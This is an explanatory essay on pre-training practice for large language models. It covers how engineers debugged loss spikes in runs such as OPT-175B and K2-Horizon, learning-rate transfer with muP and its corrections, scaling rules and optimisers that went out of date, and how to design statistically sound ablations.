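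The team fixed the bug by adding each chip's position in its group to the seed. When it repeated the comparison, runs with and without tensor parallelism matched. It also trained two models of three billion weights, one with SmolLM2's design and data and one with SmolLM3's. As expected, the SmolLM3 version did best and the original SmolLM2 did worst. All this took a day from the discovery of the gap, largely because earlier ablations had left few possible causes. The team then restarted training from the beginning, since the faulty run would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

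### OPT-175B: two months of repairs by hand

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights announced in 2022, is an unusually well-documented early case because Meta published the engineers' logbook. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter account. The team trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips and mostly copied the settings of OpenAI's GPT-3 to reduce the risk of instability.

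Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Because the team had replaced many more machines than there were manual restarts, it estimated that the software had also restarted the run automatically over 70 times. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on a personal website, puts the job's uptime at 52 to 59 per cent.

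Divergence took more judgement. When the loss rose and did not recover, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. As in the one-weight model described earlier, the steeper the loss, the lower the learning rate at which training diverges. Reducing the rate can bring the run back under that limit, but the model then learns more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also had to decide how far back to go, and they learned to use two signals. One was the size of the final layer's activations, or outputs. The other was a scaling factor needed because they stored the weights in float16, a 16-bit number format. Very small gradients round to zero in float16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If a gradient exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the step and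 lowers the factor. If the factor collapses towards zero, gradients are overflowing however little the software magnifies them. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this tended to happen when the loss diverged and the activations surged, so they chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

Other attempts had mixed results. Early in the run, the team lowered the limit for gradient clipping, which shortens any longer gradient to that limit, from 1.0 to 0.3, and this helped. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences. The team also tried switching from Adam to plain gradient descent, but the loss soon stopped falling, so they switched back.

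The usual repair changed both the learning rate and the starting point, so we can't tell from the published account whether the lower rate was always necessary. Changing both at once was understandable with nearly a thousand chips idle, but it makes the repair weak evidence of the cause.

### How engineers turned spike repairs into defaults

When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, a large model from 2022, Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint before the spike and skipped the batches around it. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the same batches did not cause spikes when researchers replayed them from different checkpoints. A spike of this kind therefore seems to require a particular batch and a particular state of the weights, rather than bad text alone, and skipping the batch avoids that combination.

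Some spikes do come from the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of a run to sequences with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through the whole context. It also describes 16 small downward spikes in each phase of training. The software had sorted duplicate documents next to one another, at about the same place in each of 16 data files, and the repeats were presumably easy to predict.

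Going back and skipping batches deals with a spike after it has happened. A different kind of remedy prevents one of its causes, the growth of attention scores. A transformer compares a vector called a query, from the current token, with a vector called a key from each token it can look back to. The score for each pair is

score = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called the softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Nothing in this formula limits the length of the vectors, so scores can keep growing during training.

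Suppose there are only two tokens to attend to, and their scores differ by s. The first token's share of the attention is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which changes with s at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when the scores are equal. When they differ by 10, it is about 0.00005, which leaves almost no gradient for correcting a bad choice. If the scores are in the hundreds, a change of a few per cent can also move nearly all the attention from one token to another.

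Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a length of √d before the comparison. The sum in the formula then cannot exceed d, so the score cannot exceed √d, which is about 11 when d is 128. (Many versions also learn a scale factor, which can raise this limit.)

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) showed that engineers can study training instabilities without a large model. At high learning rates, attention scores grew out of control in small models too, and normalisation fixed this. With it, a model with 1.2 billion weights could train at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 1,500 times the rate Zhang et al. used for an OPT model of similar size. Even with normalisation, larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate.

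Wortsman and colleagues reproduced a second instability, in the scores from which the model calculates its final probabilities, using a model with only 2.4 million weights. Adding the same number to all these scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop them from drifting together. The z-loss, which came from the PaLM team, prevents this drift by penalising the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. An engineer can now learn to recognise both faults with little compute before taking responsibility for a large run.

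Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combined a newer optimiser called Muon with a different way of limiting attention scores. When the largest score exceeds a limit τ, the software shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. A score is the product of a query and a key, so the software multiplies each set of weights by √(τ / largest score). With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 400, it halves both sets of weights and the score drops to 100. Unlike normalisation, which affects every comparison, this clipping acts only when a score is too large.

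Step 3.5 Flash tried similar clipping in another part of the network, on the weights of its runaway experts, but this only delayed the explosion. Capping the activations inside the experts stopped it.

During OPT's training, engineers had to notice growing activations and decide what to do. Query-key normalisation, which is built into the model, controls one cause of that growth. By 2026 it is common enough that Step 3.5 Flash mentions it in passing while explaining how the team sped up its chip code. An engineer who starts from a baseline that includes it may never learn to recognise the spikes it prevents.

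### Whether spikes still need people

Some loss spikes need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of text and biological data, whose loss spiked several times and recovered within a few steps. The team compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. This test takes little compute and could prevent an unnecessary rollback.

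Spikes can be harder to fix in larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose bigger version has 1.6 trillion weights, reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped them only temporarily. The spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make these worse. The team got round this by having the router choose experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the network. This adds about 20 per cent to the running time, so the software turns it on only after detecting a spike and going back a short way, and later turns it off again. The team also capped certain values inside the experts at 10, but could not fully explain why either measure works.

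DeepSeek's engineers automated the response to a spike, but they first had to find out where their spikes came from. The Step 3.5 Flash team also had to trace its spikes. The model's pre-training run had only one, but early experiments had produced sharp spikes that ruined the run. These often disappeared when the team resumed from a nearby checkpoint, which suggested a rounding problem. Simulations showed that a calculation inside Muon could occasionally produce huge errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The team moved only this calculation to float16, and the spikes stopped.

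*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026), which covers six models, gives the fullest record of how people and software share the work of debugging. Every half hour, a monitor checks the recent losses of the largest model, which has 375 billion weights. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 on at least one of them, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The software saves a checkpoint every 250 steps. If the signal is weaker, the monitor only sends engineers a message.

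This was usually enough, but in 40 cases the run had to go back further, and 35 of those followed a loss spike. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within a few steps of it. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point. A similar spike then appeared near step 200,520, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before rolling back another 500 steps solved the problem. The team deliberately set no limit on these repeats, because an engineer can tell from them that a checkpoint is bad and then decide how far back to go.

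This arrangement gives engineers little time to prevent a spike. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient's length gives early warning and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, which may already be part of it. A run that avoids the familiar, fast spikes can still fail later. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes slow "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after long training and end the run, even in architectures that largely suppress the fast ones.

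### Which debugging skills outlast a model generation

The skill of isolating a cause seems to carry over between model generations. Running SmolLM3's job on one machine, or reloading GeoGalactica's checkpoint, would make sense with any architecture. Knowledge of what a given symptom means is specific to a particular setup, and the same engineers' records contain several examples of such knowledge going out of date.

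An engineer's sense of when to expect spikes can become outdated between model generations. In the K2 Team's previous model, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the closest counterpart among the new models, only 52 per cent did. The team thinks this is because it stopped lowering the learning rate during training. The smallest new model, which kept the old kind of schedule, still had 91 per cent of its spikes in the first 40 per cent of training. An engineer who had learned to relax after the early stages would have been wrong about the next generation, even though the architecture was still a transformer.

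Advice about number formats has become outdated just as quickly. Lin and colleagues cited the OPT logbook as evidence that float16 was unstable, and trained in 32 bits instead. In Step 3.5 Flash, however, using float16 fixed an instability. Float16 covers a much narrower range of values than bfloat16 but keeps more digits, so it suits calculations in which small errors add up and values stay moderate. The collapsing loss-scale factor that guided the OPT team is also of little use with bfloat16, whose range is wide enough that engineers normally don't scale the loss.

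The K2 Team's monitor shows how quickly a codified skill can expire. Its thresholds are fixed loss values, and after the team changed the training data, the average loss went from 0.88 to 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of pre-training. Ordinary steps would therefore have exceeded the 0.97 threshold for most of the second phase unless somebody reset it. To count spikes afterwards, the team used a relative measure:

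z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation)

The typical deviation is the median distance of recent losses from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike is any step with z above 5. In one case the loss rose only from 0.89 to 1.07, but z reached about 15 because the usual fluctuation was around 0.012. The threshold doesn't need to change when the loss settles at a different level, so the team could apply the rule to all six models.

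## Setting hyperparameters

Most of the evidence on debugging skill comes from engineers' accounts of their own runs. For hyperparameters, there is also a controlled experiment. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people two hours each to tune the same image classifier, then compared each person's result with their experience.

Participants could change 15 hyperparameters. They had to choose four themselves, including the batch size and the optimiser (Adam, for example). The other 11, including the learning rate, started at common default values. Everyone had the same network, chip, random seed and 13,000 training images. Nobody knew the name of the network or the dataset, so they couldn't look up settings that had worked before. Participants could watch the loss and cancel a bad run early. Afterwards the researchers trained each person's final choice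 ten times and measured its accuracy on new images.

Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months, and 11, the "experts", had more. The rank correlation between months of experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Experienced people also reached a given accuracy in fewer attempts. Novices often guessed and went straight to the optional settings. Most of the others began with all the default settings, and everyone who did so finished above 50 per cent accuracy.

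This evidence is thin. The study covers one task, and with 31 people, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.3 to 0.8. The novices were recruited through posters and group emails and the experienced participants through a deep learning course, so the groups may also have differed in programming skill. The study compared the groups using Levene's test, which checks whether their results are equally spread out. The test can show that experts were more consistent than novices, but only the correlation supports the claim that experts had a higher average.

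The study also doesn't compare participants with random search given the same number of tries. Participants tried about 15 settings each and submitted their best. The researchers separately ran 320 random settings, which averaged 41.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. The best of 15 random settings would probably score far above that average, so some of the participants' apparent skill may just come from having several tries.

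Anand and colleagues chose the nine-month cutoff themselves, so it doesn't show when learning stops. But if people with a year or so of practice count as experts, the skill takes months to learn rather than decades, at least for small models. Its most visible part, starting from the defaults, takes one sentence to teach. A skill that people can learn in nine months also takes little effort to replace when it becomes obsolete.

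### A formula for the learning rate

Engineers can't try 15 settings on a training run that occupies hundreds of chips for a month, so they tune a small model and guess the settings for the large one. The guess is often bad because the best learning rate changes with the model's width, which is the number of values each layer passes on. In one simple image network, the best rate changed by about a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192.

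That measurement comes from *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the guess with a formula. Its method, maximal update parametrisation (muP), adjusts the initial weights and learning rates according to the model's width, so that the best settings for a narrow model also suit a wide one.

To see why width matters, take one unit in a hidden layer. It multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, where n is the width. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. The changes made in training don't cancel in this way. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient, and tends to choose directions that push the unit's output the same way. If each input has a size of about 1, a single step changes the output by about

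n × η

At width 256, a learning rate of 0.0016 changes the output by 0.41. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by 6.6, 16 times as much. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.0001, brings the change back to 0.41. Under Adam, then, the learning rate of hidden weight matrices should be proportional to 1/width.

If the whole model's learning rate were divided by 16, the input embeddings, which give each token its first vector, would hardly learn, because they don't sum over the width. The table gives the muP adjustments for this case, relative to the model of width 256.

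| Weights | Learning rate at width 4,096 | Spread of initial weights at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Output matrix | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The usual set-up would keep all the learning rates the same and reduce the spread of the output matrix only to a quarter of its original value. muP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d.

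In the best-known test, which used these two widths, Yang and colleagues ran a random search on a model with 40 million weights and copied the best settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as pre-training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its results on the evaluation tasks were comparable to those of a GPT-3 model twice its size.

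The paper reports two flaws in this comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older form of attention. It also trained in 16-bit precision, while the muP model used 32-bit precision because numerical problems had made it diverge. So the gap can't be credited to the hyperparameters alone. A test on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, is more convincing. Training diverged when the team copied settings from a small model without muP. Copying them with muP gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline.

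The muP method came with a PyTorch package, so an engineer could use it without following the derivation. Several open models have used variants of it. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files suggest xAI used muP for Grok-2.

### What muP got wrong

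The original study checked mostly on small models whether the best settings stay the same as models grow. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) points out that the original study's largest experiment was a benchmark, which left open whether the best learning rate would drift at scale. *u-μP* (2024) reports that even the small tests made transfer look misleadingly good, because they used a constant learning rate and passed over the same data many times. In a standard set-up modelled on Llama, the best settings still drifted with width. Changes to the normalisation layers and weight decay restored transfer.

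Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, PyTorch applies it like this:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × update

Here λ sets the strength of the weight decay. When muP divides η by 16, it also makes the decay 16 times weaker unless someone multiplies λ by 16. This compensated version, called "independent" weight decay, is the one that works in practice, and several teams found it by trial and error before anyone could explain it.

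Kosson and colleagues offer an explanation that undermines the original theory. After a while, the weight growth caused by updates balances the shrinkage from weight decay, and from then on each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). With ordinary weight decay, the wide model in our example would make relative changes a quarter as large as the narrow one's for the rest of training, while the independent version would make them equal.

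Keeping relative updates equal across widths is right for most of the run. In Llama-style models, the researchers measured how strongly a layer's updates align with its inputs, relative to how strongly its weights do. At the start this ratio grows with width, as muP assumes, but it soon falls to about 1 at every width. The lower learning rate for wide models therefore helps mainly early in training, where it acts like a longer warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises from zero). A stronger warmup schedule gave most of the same benefit. Engineers who used muP with independent weight decay had chosen a method that worked, but not for the reason they believed. The 2022 paper had listed weight decay among the settings that muP does not transfer.

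The assumption fails partly because of batch size. If a batch holds one example, plain gradient descent moves the weights exactly along that example's input. A large batch averages over many inputs, so the update lines up less well with any one of them. In the theory, the network is infinitely wide, but in practice the batch is often large compared with the width.

The batch size also changes the best learning rate directly. Averaging over B samples divides the variance of the gradient noise by B, so the noise in a step has a variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate. To keep that variance constant, η must grow in proportion to √B. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, derived a matching rule for AdamW in which the weight decay λ also grows in proportion to √B. An engineer should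 double both η and λ when the batch size quadruples, and halve both when the number of training tokens quadruples at the same batch size. In their experiments at Apple, the best learning rate drifted without these corrections.

Depth needs its own rule, because the theory behind muP covers only width. In one test on image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reused a learning rate from a 12-layer network. That rate worked well for three larger models of similar depth, but a much deeper one underfitted, and its test accuracy stalled until the learning rate fell. Apple's version makes each layer add less to the signal in networks with more layers.

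With so many corrections, it is fair to ask whether the theory is worth the trouble. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tried simply fitting a curve. They trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes at different learning rates, found the best rate for each size and amount of data, and obtained

best learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

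where N is the model size and D the number of training tokens. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate gave better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests than muP did, although their muP already included corrections for depth, weight decay and training length.

If the team tried all seven learning rates at all four sizes, the search behind the fitted formula took about nine-tenths as much compute as the 12-billion run, so it is worthwhile only for a laboratory that will reuse the formula on larger models. The two approaches also differ on how the best rate changes with training length. Ten times as much data lowers it by 55 per cent in the fitted formula and by 68 per cent under Apple's square-root rule. The difference may come from the learning-rate schedules, since Zhou and colleagues held the rate constant after warmup and Apple's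 researchers let it fall.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that muP keeps the best learning rate stable, but only for linear networks, which are far simpler than transformers. For real models, the evidence for the formula is experimental, and each change of recipe is a reason to repeat the experiments.

### Rules of thumb that expired

Before choosing a learning rate, a team has to decide how large a model to train. Pre-training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so with a fixed compute budget a larger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured large models. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training 175 billion weights on only 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per weight.

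In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues redid the analysis and concluded that a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 21 per weight. If that ratio holds at other sizes, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 50 billion weights on about a trillion tokens.

Hoffmann's team put the difference down to the learning-rate schedule. At the time, most teams lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve:

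η = ½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current step and T the planned last step. Kaplan's team used the same T for all its runs. A model that stops a third of the way through the schedule still has 75 per cent of the peak learning rate, and its loss is higher than it would have been with a schedule that ended at that step. Training on less data than planned therefore looked worse than it was, and the team misjudged how much a model of a given size benefits from extra data. As a result, the 2020 advice was wrong on the question it was meant to answer.

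Hoffmann's 2022 rule of 21 training tokens per weight is still a reasonable way to get the lowest loss from a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which most teams now take into account. SmolLM3 has three billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or nearly 3,700 per weight. Under Hoffmann's rule, the same compute should have gone into a model of about 40 billion weights, which would have needed about 13 times as much computation per generated token and would not have fitted on a phone. Hugging Face describes such "overtraining" as standard practice by 2025. Hoffmann's ratio no longer determines the size of most released models, but engineers still use it to set up small experiments and get useful baselines from it.

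The cosine schedule went out of fashion because its formula includes the length of the run, T. A team must therefore fix T in advance, and has to start again if it later gets more chips. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), introduced in a 2024 paper, holds the learning rate constant after warmup and lowers it only at the end, usually over the last 10 to 20 per cent of training. A team can decide during the run when to start lowering it.

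In Hugging Face's own comparison, the cosine schedule was ahead for most of the run, but WSD caught up during its final phase and the two finished level. What engineers knew about cosine schedules is therefore still true, and cosine is no worse if the length of the run is certain, but it has become suboptimal for teams that want to keep the length flexible. The habits built around cosine needed more revision. Anyone who compares the two schedules halfway through will wrongly conclude that WSD is worse, unless they first lower the learning rate on a copy of the WSD checkpoint. Most published formulas for the best learning rate also assumed a cosine schedule, which is one reason Zhou and colleagues had to fit a new formula.

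Adam lasted longer. Hugging Face found that Adam's main settings had barely changed over several years, with Llama 1 to 3 and DeepSeek's first three generations using the same three values. The company's late-2025 survey of language models listed Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as using Muon and "everyone else" as using AdamW. By July 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) counted Muon's growing adoption among the important changes since 2025.

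Adam adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix of proposed changes breaks down into directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to about 1. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, both become about 1, so the model also learns from the weaker one.

A conversion factor lets engineers apply most of what they have learned about Adam's learning rates to Muon. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the entries of a Muon update have a typical size of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Multiplying them by 0.2 × √4,096 raises that to 0.2, about the size Zhou and colleagues measured for AdamW. Apte explains that engineers can then use the same base learning rate for both optimisers. They still need both, because Muon works only on matrices and AdamW usually handles the remaining weights.

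Choosing AdamW may therefore be suboptimal now, but what people know about it is still true and relevant. The SmolLM3 team found that a well-tuned Muon beat AdamW in a one-billion-weight model (a fair comparison has to tune each optimiser separately). Muon was also more sensitive to the learning rate, and at three billion weights it diverged more often. The tensor-parallelism bug may have been the cause, but the team never confirmed this and trained SmolLM3 with AdamW.

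Engineers still use weight decay, but the reason for using it has changed. Researchers introduced it to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, but a modern language model sees so much text that overfitting is unlikely. Apte argues that weight decay now helps mainly by stabilising training and lowering the final loss, while Kosson and colleagues describe it as a second learning rate, which controls the size of each step relative to the weights. An engineer who copied a value of 0.1 from an earlier model would have done just as well without knowing this.

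If weight decay is no longer used to prevent overfitting, its strength need not stay constant. Apte multiplied the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that it fades faster towards the end of training. A model with 930 million weights then reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The change takes only a few lines of code, but the result comes from a single author and may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

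### What people still have to decide

Even without a formula, a computer can do much of the searching. The simplest method, grid search, tries every combination, which quickly becomes impractical as hyperparameters are added. Trying three values for each of Anand's 15 hyperparameters would take more than 14 million runs. Random search tries only a random sample of the combinations, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which setting to try next.

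Automatic search can also handle more settings than a person would want to tune. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a program to tune separate settings for 13 kinds of component in a model with 50 million weights. With the best shared settings, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. The separate settings still helped when transferred to a run with about 600 times the compute, but the speed-up fell from 2.3 times to 1.32 times. Random search was inefficient because many settings lay beyond sharp "cliffs" where training diverged. It was more practical to search near settings that already worked. Anand's experienced participants did much the same by starting from the defaults.

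Zhou and colleagues, however, gained nothing from giving four groups of components their own learning rates. Both results could be right, because Apple's program also tuned the initial weights, the weight decay and Adam's other settings.

Even so, practitioners have been slow to hand over tuning to automated methods. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 practitioners and a survey of 71 on why so many still tuned by hand or used grid search. It identifies six goals, only one of which was getting the best model. Some people tuned by hand to understand the model better, and available computing power also affected the choice of method. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that practitioners were unwilling to take responsibility for a model they didn't understand. The survey predates most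 large language model projects, where the cost of a run leaves less room for trial and error. But the wish to understand seems reasonable, because an engineer who has watched a model fail at too high a learning rate will recognise the same failure in a more important run.

The decisions that remain are often about risk. The SmolLM3 team tested learning rates on a three-billion-weight model and found that 0.0002 was much faster than 0.0001, and 0.0003 slightly better than 0.0002. They chose 0.0002 because the small gain from 0.0003 did not justify a greater chance of instability in a month-long run. Batch sizes between two and four million tokens gave nearly the same loss, so they chose one for speed. Hugging Face notes that performance is usually stable over a wide range of settings, so finding the exact optimum rarely helps much. A search program, or an AI agent running one, could have made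 the same choices if somebody had told it how to weigh a slightly lower loss against a higher risk of a failed run.

Somebody also has to notice when a formula no longer fits the model. Yang and colleagues proposed a test that takes little compute, which is to train networks of several widths for a few steps and check that the outputs of each layer change by similar amounts. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied it to an extension of muP published earlier in 2025, the extension failed. It used the wrong scaling rule for one tiny constant in Adam, and the error affected only the input embeddings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also had to work out a new rule for query-key normalisation. When a wider model has more attention heads, they all share the same few normalisation weights, so the rules for ordinary normalisation layers don't apply.

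## Designing small experiments, and what guides written from 2019 to 2026 agree on

Engineers settle most questions about a new recipe with ablations, small tests of one change at a time. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100. According to Hugging Face, these tests used about 115,000 chip-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main pre-training run.

The team's rule was "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." It covered new architectures, library upgrades and two-line code fixes. It also allowed changes that made the model faster, smaller or more stable without hurting the results too much. The rule exists because engineers often guess wrong about what will help, for instance whether a method from an arXiv paper will improve a small model.

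### How to run an ablation

An ablation needs a baseline. For most of its tests, the SmolLM3 team copied the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and trained it on 45 billion tokens. One run took eight H100 chips about a day and a half, roughly a thousandth of the chip time of the main run, so the team could try many ideas that might fail.

The engineer then changes one component, but keeping everything else constant takes some care. A language model has a table of input embeddings and an output matrix of the same size, and small models often use one set of weights for both. In the SmolLM3 team's baseline, that table has 128,256 rows of 2,048 numbers, or 263 million weights. Giving the output its own matrix makes the model about a fifth larger, so the engineer has to shrink something else, because any improvement might otherwise come from the extra size.

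Both versions also need the same tuning effort. Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) is the most methodical guide on this point. Its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts hyperparameters by their role in the experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the engineer wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter needs separate tuning for each version to keep the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold for other values. In a test of whether a network should have more layers, the number of layers is scientific and the learning rate is a nuisance, since a deeper network often needs a lower rate. An engineer who reuses the old rate may blame the added layers for a poor result that the rate caused.

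Next she has to compare the result with the noise. Two runs that differ only in their random seed will get slightly different scores. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/n)

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a baseline model with 1.2 billion weights three times, using a different random seed each time. The standard deviation of its average score on 12 tests was 0.21 percentage points. If two versions are each run once, a difference of less than about 0.6 points could easily be luck, and this threshold drops to about 0.3 points if each is run three times.

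A team that runs many ablations will still sometimes mistake luck for improvement. If it tests 100 useless changes and accepts any result that luck would produce only 5 per cent of the time, it should expect to adopt about five of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

The last step is to check that the result holds at a larger scale. For its final ablations, the SmolLM3 team used the full three-billion-weight model but trained it on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, was too large for this, so Moonshot AI ran some of its ablations on a three-billion-weight model. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model but needs to test a helpful one for longer before relying on it. A team that follows this advice will miss any idea that helps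 only large models, but that seems reasonable because nobody can test every failure at full size.

Some readers of the playbook objected to changing one thing at a time, because statisticians have had more efficient designs for almost a century. Suppose a team has three candidate changes. Testing every combination takes eight runs, and each run helps measure all three effects, because half the runs include a given change and half don't. Each estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√2, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result. To get the same precision one change at a time, the team would need four runs of the baseline and four of each change, or 16 in all. The eight-run design also shows whether two changes help only together.

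Testing changes in combination works less well when a combination may diverge, since a failed run leaves the comparison missing a result, and when someone has to find a bug afterwards. Hugging Face adds each successful change to the baseline before testing the next one. If there is compute to spare, it suggests then removing the changes one by one to see which still matter.

### Published improvements that failed a second test

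Researchers who invent a change usually also choose the baseline, the tests and the tuning effort, and independent re-tests show how much this matters. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why people were still using nearly the original transformer after three years of proposed improvements. They implemented the proposals in one codebase at Google and compared them with a baseline of 223 million weights. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens, then measured its loss and its scores on language tasks. To estimate noise, they repeated the first eighth of each run five times. The baseline's loss after that first eighth was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

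Of the 51 variants in the results, only 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and five of those were versions of one idea, the gated linear unit. An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each through a simple function. A gated unit computes two sums and multiplies them, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The best version, SwiGLU, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without reducing speed.

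The other successes were mostly small changes, changes that made the model bigger or slower, and changes whose inventors had developed them in the same codebase. The last group is the most relevant to tacit knowledge, because those inventors may have known details of the code that don't appear in a paper, or may have kept adjusting their ideas until they suited that code. In either case, a reader with a different codebase would not get the published result.

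To find out whether they had made mistakes in their code, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and the six who replied all found it correct. A more serious objection is that they used the same hyperparameters for nearly every variant, and those settings might suit the baseline best. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They also argued that a useful change should work without special tuning.

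The few winners of the 2021 tests are still in use. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are now part of the standard design. RMS normalisation, a simplified way of rescaling a layer's values, improved the loss slightly and made training about 5 per cent faster. Mixture-of-experts models also did well in the tests, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use that design. An engineer in 2021 could have learned a good deal about the architectures of 2026 from this one controlled comparison.

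Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation. They trained each variant on 23 billion tokens with identical settings, then trained some again at three billion weights. The table gives the change in average test score, in percentage points, for five of the variants.

| Change | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
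|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets small attention shares to zero) | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm (moves some of the normalisation) | +0.7 | Diverged |
| Query-key normalisation | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Query-key normalisation with another gated unit | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Sigmoid attention (drops the softmax) | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant after Bonferroni correction at the smaller size. At the larger size, HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds, within a few hundred steps of the same point. Sigmoid attention shows the risk of judging by loss alone, because its loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's.

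The corrected figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. HybridNorm had only one run at 1.2 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues treated the noise as known although they had estimated it from three runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises HybridNorm's uncorrected p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, from about 0.001 to about 0.11. Softpick has better evidence because it also had three runs, but correcting for 19 tests raises its p-value from 0.005 to 0.10.

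All seven promising changes that finished training at three billion weights beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, so they may help more than the smaller models suggested. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, and if that run was unlucky, every change would look good. The claim that most changes fail is best supported for the 1.2-billion-weight models and the shared recipe. Two of the failures, HyperConnections and AttnRes, come from researchers who reported gains in much larger models, and the version of HyperConnections that Zhao and colleagues tested left out part of the original method.

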